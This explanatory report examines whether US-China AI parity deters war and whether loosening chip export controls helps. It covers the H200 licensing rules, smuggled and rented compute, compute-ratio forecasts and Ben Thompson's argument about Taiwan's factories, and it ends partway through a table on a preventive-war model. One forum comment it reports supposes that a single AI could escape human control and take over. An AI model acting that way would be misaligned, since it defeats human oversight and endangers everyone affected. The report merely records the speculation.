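# AI Parity with China as a Deterrence Argument, and the Case for Loosening Chip Export Controls

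## What does the parity argument claim?

The parity argument is that the world is safer when the United States and China have roughly equal capabilities in artificial intelligence (AI), because each can then deter the other. If China saw America pulling far ahead, it might take desperate risks to stop it. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Some supporters of the parity argument conclude that loosening those controls, as the Trump administration did in December 2025 when it agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would make war less likely as well as earn money.

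### Chips, compute and deterrence

An AI chip is a processor that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly by doing many calculations at once. These multiplications are most of the arithmetic an AI model needs. Developers use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting it against vast amounts of data until it performs well, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. Compute is the computing power that both jobs take. A company with more compute can train a stronger model and run more copies at once. Dwarkesh Patel gave a military example in the podcast interview *Jensen Huang* (2026), telling Huang, who runs the American chip designer Nvidia, that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand.

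People disagree about how much compute matters compared with other factors. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive now at the Asia Society, spent most of the last two decades in China. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (2026), he roughly estimated that ten times the compute might halve a model's error rate, while a small change to the algorithm can bring a five- or tenfold gain.

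Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, as it does nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC packages the processors with memory from South Korean and American firms, and another contractor in Taiwan assembles the finished racks. The world's main supply of AI compute therefore comes from Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and a war between China and the United States is easiest to imagine over the island.

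To deter someone is to prevent an action by making them expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. The standard example is nuclear deterrence. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. States later came to rely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this mutual deterrence, which is that neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither should start one. Mutual deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving the first strike, not on equal numbers, so anyone who argues from the Cold War to AI parity needs a further reason to think equality would deter.

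A separate body of theory explains why a state might attack a rival that has not yet done anything. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because an attack seems imminent. Writers on AI often blur the two. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, warn of "preemptive conflict", but the reasoning they describe, that war now is better than war later, is preventive. That reasoning rests on what political scientists call a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but its rival knows that nothing will hold it to the promise once it has that strength.

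Parity means rough equality, but a claim of parity is useful only if it specifies what is equal. Two countries with equal stocks of chips can have unequal models, since their researchers and algorithms differ, and even equal models don't guarantee equal armed forces. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that the American military can take more than twelve months to certify a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model twenty months old. If such delays are typical, a lead of a few months in the laboratory may give no military advantage.

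### The chain of reasoning

In full, the argument for selling chips as a way to keep the peace has five links:

1. A large American lead in AI threatens China's security.
2. A state under such a threat takes greater risks: it races carelessly, sabotages its rival or goes to war.
3. Rough equality removes the motive for those risks and lets each side deter the other.
4. Selling chips to China moves the two countries towards equality.
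5. The gain in stability is worth more than what the United States gives up.

The threat is real only if a lead in AI turns into power over other states, or if Chinese leaders at least believe it will. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. In this literature, the usual route to it is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. This could quickly widen a small lead until it reached superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that supremacy depends on the size of the gap, not on reaching some threshold a week early. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, the paper argues, China is unlikely to lose its standing.

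Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. One substantial reason for doubt is that even a very capable AI might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and potentially dozens of surviving warheads would be enough for retaliation. Another is that many influential people in China doubt that the current kind of model leads to superintelligence at all. Evidence about Beijing's beliefs would therefore be more useful for assessing this step of the argument than evidence about the technology's capabilities.

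Whether fear leads to recklessness is a separate question, and each of the three kinds of recklessness needs its own evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns of careless racing, in which foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to use sabotage to disable any state's bid for AI dominance, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected to lose its power, would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, which could range from hacking to missile strikes. Multiplying the two estimates gives roughly a 42 percent chance that China would both expect the loss and act on it.

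The parity argument is hardest to make about war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research institute RAND, examined three scenarios in which the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, might lead to an attack. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding. That finding complicates the parity argument. If the more likely attacker is a leader about to lose its monopoly, helping the laggard catch up could provoke the attack that parity is meant to prevent, unless the help comes before any monopoly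 exists.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible runaway in the other side's AI might lead a country to take a similar risk.

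Goldstein and Salib give the clearest defence of the claim that parity weakens the incentive to race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the start, might reasonably run. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They then suppose that the prize isn't fixed and that each step ahead is worth more than the last, so that a 5 percent better AI brings about 5 percent more of the world's output but a 10 percent better one brings 20 percent. A country that is already ahead then has the strongest reason to continue, while two countries near a tie have the weakest, because early gains are small and the opponent can match them.

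The parity argument depends heavily on the option to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that if winning and losing are the only possible outcomes, a runner at the starting line should run as hard as possible. On their account, equality makes a truce more attractive, so the footrace gives no reason to expect calm when no truce is on offer. A close race could also reduce the motive for war while increasing the motive for haste. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China might refrain from attacking if it thought it had a good enough chance of reaching superintelligence first, but that this would require a dangerously close race in which almost all resources for AI development went toward that goal.

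The two sides would also have to know that they were equal, which is difficult because AI capability, unlike missiles, mostly cannot be counted. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about the balance, and warn that both sides could enter a war thinking their chances were good. The fear of a runaway lead can also support remedies other than equality. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that making a rival more confident that America will not trample it might be enough, and China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends that the United States keep a "restrained advantage" and cooperate conditionally.

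Selling chips to China moves it towards parity only if a shortage of chips is what holds it back, Chinese companies buy them, and American laboratories do not extend their lead at the same time. Advocates of loosening often cite evidence that undercuts the first condition. Graylin reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. If so, the controls did little, and lifting them would do little to close the gap. The parity argument holds only if the controls are slowing China down, as their defenders believe. Brundage and Werner (2025), in AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, take a middle position, arguing that the controls have on balance slowed China's catching up but only postpone a world in which China has very powerful AI.

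Patel gave Huang an example of the possible harm from letting China have more chips. Anthropic, an American AI company, was the first to reach a new level of hacking ability, with its model Mythos, and held the model back while American firms repaired their software. With more compute, a Chinese company might have reached that level first. Showing that stability is worth such losses would require estimating how much a given quantity of chips lowers the chance of war. Delaney's percentages do not provide that estimate, because they concern a world in which only America has superintelligence, not the effect of a chip shipment.

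### Equality, dependence and commerce

Many people who want to sell China more chips are not seeking parity. Some want China to keep depending on American and Taiwanese suppliers, because a country has reason not to attack factories it relies on and because the supplier keeps some leverage. The technology analyst Ben Thompson reasons this way about TSMC. This aim is hard to reconcile with parity, since a country that cannot do without another's factories is not its equal in chips. If a policy filled Chinese data centres with Nvidia hardware but left Chinese chipmaking years behind, a defender of dependence would call it a success, while a defender of parity would have to ask what would happen if the supplier stopped deliveries.

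Huang is the main proponent of the commercial case. In the interview with Patel, he described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, chips above it and applications at the top, and argued that the United States should win every layer. China is the world's second largest computing market and, by Huang's figures, has half the world's AI developers. Developers write for hardware that people already own, so a company that leaves a market loses sales and also the software that would have been written for its products. Huang fears that Chinese models, which are often free to download, will come to run best on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, and that demand for those chips will spread with the models to India, Africa and the Middle East. Patel objected that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones sold well in China without locking customers in. Huang replied that people hardly ever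 change computing platforms, though they change car brands easily.

Huang is not making a parity argument. Huang said repeatedly that the United States "ought to be ahead", with the newest chips first and in the greatest numbers, and rejected shipping everything to China. Huang comes close to the language of reassurance in saying that turning China into an enemy is probably not the way to a safe world, but the remedy Huang proposes is dialogue between researchers. Huang also insists that China already has plenty of chips, and if that is right, Nvidia's sales would hardly change the balance.

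Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, accepts the first half of the parity argument. In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Triolo argues that uncertainty about who is close to AGI could prompt attacks on data centres, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from TSMC. Triolo puts the most weight on either government's perception that the other is ahead. Triolo's proposals are mostly diplomatic: talks between the two governments, a revival of the international AI safety meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more open publication of models. Triolo would also ease controls on inference hardware as a confidence-building gesture, but does not call for parity.

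Graylin reaches a similar policy from nearly opposite premises. Graylin doubts that any lead in AI can be decisive, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and wants Washington to limit its controls to genuine military threats and weapons of mass destruction. Graylin argues that denying China chips pushes it to build its own supply chain, which makes it less dependent on the United States and reduces American leverage. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Graylin added that states have pointed weapons at each other for decades without using them, and that AI will be no different. If deterrence already holds, it does not require equal AI. Graylin also said that Beijing had turned down the H200, a chip perhaps twice as good as Huawei's, to protect a market for Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would presumably have bought the chip if it were desperate to close the gap.

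Goldstein and Salib agree that the threat and the danger of war are real and that parity has a calming effect, but they propose a joint laboratory rather than chip sales. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, with profits and control split equally, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at the same time.

People link chips to peace most openly on internet forums about AI risk. One contributor tentatively suggests that China is unlikely to accept weaker AI than America's, so an agreement to pause development would probably have to set equal limits, which Washington would find harder to accept the wider its lead. The same writer wonders whether this is why the nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up, but has little confidence in parts of the argument.

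Another commenter argues more bluntly that if China thinks AI is very important and sees America winning, it has a strong incentive to start a war over Taiwan that could turn nuclear, so selling it chips lowers the chance of nuclear war. The commenter answers the objection that Chinese developers may be careless about safety by arguing that a single AI is less likely to escape human control and take over if several advanced AIs arrive together. Someone replied that Beijing will try to take Taiwan regardless of chip sales, because of ideology, public feeling and the wish for a lasting advantage in semiconductors. The original comment covers every step of the parity argument in a few sentences, without evidence for any of them. No author appears to have defended the whole argument at length.

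## What has the United States restricted, and how far behind is China?

The United States has changed its rules on selling chips to China several times since 2022, sometimes loosening them, and Chinese companies have got around the rules by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. The rules are therefore a poor guide to how much compute China has.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the aim was to keep China from developing or running AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips working together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats the target as AI rather than semiconductors themselves. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and by 2030 a leading model might need millions.

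The United States and its allies also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Those restrictions keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on the 7-nanometre process, the one used to make Nvidia's A100. Without the restrictions, the ban on Nvidia's chips would have mattered less, since Chinese factories could have made better substitutes.

The US Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the changes covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for it to 21 more countries under a US arms embargo. From that November, companies headquartered in China also needed a licence to receive advanced chips at their sites in other countries.

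In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have controlled exports of some closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance deadline. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

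The announcement caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) described a possible gap that might have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licences. On 31 May 2026, Commerce issued guidance that the headquarters requirement had applied all along. But Hogan Lovells pointed out that data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice.

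By then Washington had also loosened the controls deliberately. Until December 2025, the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy was the H20, a degraded version of the H200 with less than a sixth of its processing power. On 8 December, the administration announced it would approve sales of the H200. It had declined to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for the Chinese market.

The terms came a month later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. It now reviews them case by case for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips, on several conditions:

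- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of it to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

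The US government also wants a share of the revenue. The Cipher Brief notes that this arrangement could leave American companies financing the Chinese AI meant to replace them. Trump put the share at 25 percent when he announced the policy, but the January rule does not list the payment as a condition. The volume cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit China's total purchases of American compute.

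Under these controls, Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia chips in other companies' data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to an overseas data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

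Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the threshold. Commerce rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. The licence requirement applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, provides these customers with more than 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H200s, which is far fewer than a leading developer needs.

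The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, and formally repeals the diffusion rule. Four days after the November rule took effect, Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and to six other South-East Asian entities.

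By December 2026, the US government was still willing to license H200 sales to China while closing off the ways Chinese companies got better chips.

### How many H200s arrived

Very few of the chips that Washington approved for sale have reached mainland China. By May 2026 it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His count included Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

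ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, although Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese regulators wanted the two companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. The regulators told companies they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

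Many companies evidently did. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited Reuters sources who said in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. If Kessler's account was also right, nearly all of them arrived after mid-July. Several large internet companies had brought in about 10,000 each, which suggests authorised deliveries to the mainland totalled tens of thousands. These figures come from unnamed sources, and neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government has confirmed them.

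The stockpile of H200s that Beijing is keeping out is roughly equivalent to what Huawei, China's main chip company, can make in a year. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200 but has less memory bandwidth. By that measure, 600,000 H200s match at least a million 910Cs. McGuire's middle forecast for Huawei's entire output in 2026 is a million chips, half of them weaker than the 910C.

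Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules.

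The Chinese government is rationing Nvidia's H200s. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. This policy gives Chinese developers some help with training, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest, while reserving a large market for Huawei. McGuire, writing in December 2025, thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a ploy to obtain better chips. Beijing was then offered a better chip and still refused most of the supply. It may be holding out for Blackwell, but a lasting preference for domestic production is a simpler explanation.

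Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in revenue for its current quarter. That forecast assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Smuggled and rented chips

Illegal imports have probably given China far more compute than licensed ones. In *No Red Flags* (2026), the semiconductor analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that comes to between 750,000 and a million chips.

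Part of their evidence is a mismatch in customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for some of the gap. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost on average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are that expensive.

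They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, far less than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. Nanos and colleagues base the larger total partly on private sources and believe that re-exports from the United States are the biggest channel, so outsiders can check only part of their estimate. Even the trade visible in public data seems to be several times the authorised H200 deliveries.

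Rented compute is harder to count because the chips never enter China and the contracts are private. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies, but gives no total. The November rule is already having an effect there. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators who had signed up Chinese customers are looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and that banks have frozen lending to such projects. They add that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

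### How large is the gap?

China is closest to the United States in the quality of its models, further behind in the compute it can use, and furthest behind in chipmaking.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China had about 15 percent of the world's installed compute and that countries other than China and the United States had 10 percent. That leaves about 75 percent for the United States, five times China's share. The paper expects these shares to hold through 2027, even with smuggling at its present rate and growing Chinese production. By its figures, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025 and, by a tentative estimate, paid 60 percent more for their compute than they would have without the controls. Together these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute.

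The gap in domestic chip output is much wider. McGuire calculates that Huawei's chips would provide 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those figures rest on assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei, with its production rising from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. The middle forecast falls from just under 3 percent to 1 percent over the same period. Huawei falls further behind even while making far more chips, because Nvidia is also expanding production and each new generation of Nvidia chips is much more powerful. Based on the two companies' published plans, McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times as powerful in late 2027.

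McGuire wants the controls kept, and the forecasts date from December 2025, but later evidence fits them. The Hudson Institute, which also favours controls, reported in 2026 that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to autumn 2026, whereas McGuire had assumed only a 50 percent increase in the number of chips. Huawei's starting point is less certain. Estimates of its 2025 production ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips, some of which contained parts that TSMC had illicitly made for Huawei in Taiwan.

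If China depended on Huawei alone, the gap in installed compute would be heading for about 50 to 1. The actual gap is closer to 5 or 6 to 1 because Chinese companies use a lot of American compute that they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled or rented.

China's AI models are months behind American ones, though estimates of the gap differ. In August, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, that the G7 countries and their partners dominated China in chips and cloud computing but were only at parity with it in AI models. Graylin estimated the gap at two or three months. In late November, Parekh put the American lead at three to six months, stretching to nine as Washington and the American laboratories cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs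 of a better one. The nine-month figure is one commentator's estimate, made too soon after the new rule to have been tested.

All these estimates may be too low, because outsiders compare models that companies have released. Anthropic held back Mythos, and a Chinese model that matches the best public American model may be well behind the best private one. Distillation also tends to make the followers look closer than they are. It can help a laboratory catch up quickly, but only with models that already exist and while the leader lets it see their outputs.

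### Two policies and their effect on the ratio

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, is the most direct test of the claim that selling chips to China moves the two countries towards equality. Goujon and Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two opposite policies.

In the transactional scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress prevent chip smuggling and unregulated compute rental, and withdraw the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on whether Chinese factories manage to make many more AI chips.

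| American compute for each unit available to Chinese firms | 2027 | 2030, Chinese production grows strongly | 2030, Chinese production grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12. Since the American total stays about the same, Chinese firms would have to lose half of the compute they would otherwise have. That is roughly how much they rely on smuggling, rental and licensed H200s combined.

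The table supports a weak form of the parity argument's fourth link. Loosening export controls narrows the compute gap however much China produces, but doesn't close it. Even in China's best case, the United States has three times as much compute in 2030. Anyone who thinks deterrence requires equal compute would have to support loosening the controls well beyond the transactional policy.

How much loosening matters depends on how much Huawei and SMIC produce. If Chinese production stays weak, American policy moves the ratio between 17 and 5, but if production grows strongly, the range is only 5 to 3.

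American policy may itself affect Chinese production. Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chips faster. If they are right, strict enforcement would lead to strong Chinese production and a transactional policy to weak production. The 2030 ratio would then be 5 to 1 either way, so loosening would not bring China closer to parity. If China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States does, as its treatment of the H200 suggests, loosening does narrow the gap.

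Much of China's gain in the transactional scenario comes from renting chips that American companies can switch off. A ratio of 5 to 1 that includes rented chips could rise sharply in a crisis, when China would need the compute to deter anyone. This policy looks more like the dependence that some supporters of chip sales want than like parity. It might still suit Beijing better than H200 imports, since companies that rent abroad leave the mainland market to Huawei, but Beijing would be accepting the vulnerability it has been trying to escape.

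A looser export policy could in principle bring equality, at least for a time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much new compute each country would acquire in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China. With sales of the B30A, its advantage would fall below 4 to 1. If every American chip company sold comparable products to China in the largest quantities considered, China would be slightly ahead, at 1.1 to 1. These figures cover only one year's additions, so the United States would keep its advantage in chips already installed. The export scenarios also assume that Beijing would allow the imports.

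Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy that falls between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. The ratio might then stay in the single digits for several years.

### Why a compute ratio is not a capability ratio

One way to interpret a sixfold lead in compute is to convert it into time, since six times the compute doesn't make AI six times as good, and it isn't obvious what that would mean. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would be about fifteen months behind. The estimates place Chinese models between parity and nine months behind, so Chinese developers are doing better than their compute alone would predict.

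Better algorithms explain part of this, and DeepSeek is the best-known case. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reported that its R1 model appeared to match OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute, thanks partly to new algorithms that made training and running its models more efficient. That led many people to question the assumption behind the controls. But DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper, so efficiency had not ended the shortage.

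Evidence from the American side supports the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls and has no obvious interest in playing down the role of hardware. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

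A Chinese company could complete a run of that size with very few chips. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received could complete 10^26 operations in a little over nine months. ByteDance would still need to know how to get a frontier model out of that many operations.

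Acquiring that knowledge takes compute as well, which is why Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers must test their ideas, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe the relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

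Suppose the two countries have equally good researchers and devote the same share of their compute to research. With a 17 to 1 advantage in compute, American software would then progress about 3.6 times as fast as China's. At 5 to 1 it would progress about 2.1 times as fast, and at 3 to 1 about 1.6 times. In this model, even the largest change in Rhodium Group's ratios, from 17 to 5, lowers the ratio of speeds by less than half. The exponents are a rough guess, and the equation leaves out copying, which helps the country that is behind.

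The equation also treats labour as separate from compute, which is becoming less accurate as AI does more of the research. A laboratory whose researchers are mostly AI models can add labour by running more copies, which takes more chips. If labour grew in proportion to compute, the two exponents would add up to one, and a country with 17 times the compute would make progress 17 times as fast. Compute ratios would then matter much more than they have so far, and a shipment of chips that has little effect on the balance between today's models could greatly affect later ones.

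## Would a widening American lead push China to attack Taiwan's chip factories?

If AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI, a country's supply of chips will matter more. Most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles can reach. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and lived in Taiwan for nearly two decades, concludes that a large American lead in AI could provoke China to attack those factories. He wants the United States to sell China chips partly to prevent such an attack.

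### Thompson's argument and remedy

Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025) that China used to have two reasons to leave Taiwan alone. It needed chips from TSMC, whose factories would probably not survive a war. It could also wait without losing ground, because its manufacturing and military strength were growing every year relative to America's.

American export controls weakened both reasons. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and later rules kept the best chips from other Chinese companies, so China had less to lose if the factories were destroyed. Meanwhile, the American AI industry came to depend completely on those factories. If the United States was also about to gain militarily useful AI that China could not build, waiting no longer favored China.

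Thompson put this more bluntly in January 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on a place that China could easily destroy with missiles, without an invasion. He argued that if only the United States had AI that gave it an "unassailable advantage militarily", China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board".

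Thompson's remedy has four parts. The United States should:

- let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made at TSMC;
- let them buy Nvidia's best chips;
- close the loopholes in the ban on selling China chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers fall further behind;
- subsidise chip factories at home, for older kinds of chip as well as the most advanced.

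Thompson expects that if Huawei could use TSMC's better process, it would send less work to SMIC and feel less urgency about replacing foreign suppliers. China would then again have something to lose by attacking Taiwan. In March 2026, on the talk show TBPN, Thompson described a narrower offer of chips "a generation or two behind" the best. The H200 fits that description, and Thompson had welcomed the decision to sell it. But Thompson still wanted Chinese companies to be able to use TSMC, which would give China more than chip sales would, since Huawei could have its own designs made on the same process as Nvidia's. Washington's November 2026 rule instead makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

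In *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, a weekly summary from Stratechery, Rangoola describes the plan's aim as making China "just as dependent on Taiwan as we are". This would make the two countries equally vulnerable but not equal overall, and Thompson means even the equal vulnerability to be temporary. Once American factories could supply the American AI industry, the United States would no longer need Taiwan, while China still would. Chinese leaders would notice that the plan ends with China at a disadvantage.

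Thompson admits that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI" but accepts this drawback for two reasons. DeepSeek's success cast doubt on whether controls could keep China out of AI at all, and Thompson thinks a China that depends on Taiwan is safer than one that doesn't.

### Why a declining state might start a war

Wars are destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason rational leaders sometimes fight instead. Nobody can hold a rising state to today's settlement, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

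In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the terms it will have to accept later in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, whether or not it ever invaded Germany. Chinese leaders might similarly expect an America with far better AI to dictate terms on Taiwan or trade without going to war.

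A two-period version of Fearon's model shows when war is worthwhile. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war keeps all of it permanently. The declining state would win with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it fought later, and fighting would do it harm worth c. A share d of the total value lies in the future, and the rest lies in the present.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect p1 − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it at once is the whole of the present value, 1 − d. Later, the rising state will concede only enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. Attack therefore pays if:

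p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c)

The table takes p1 as 0.5 and d as 0.9.

| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
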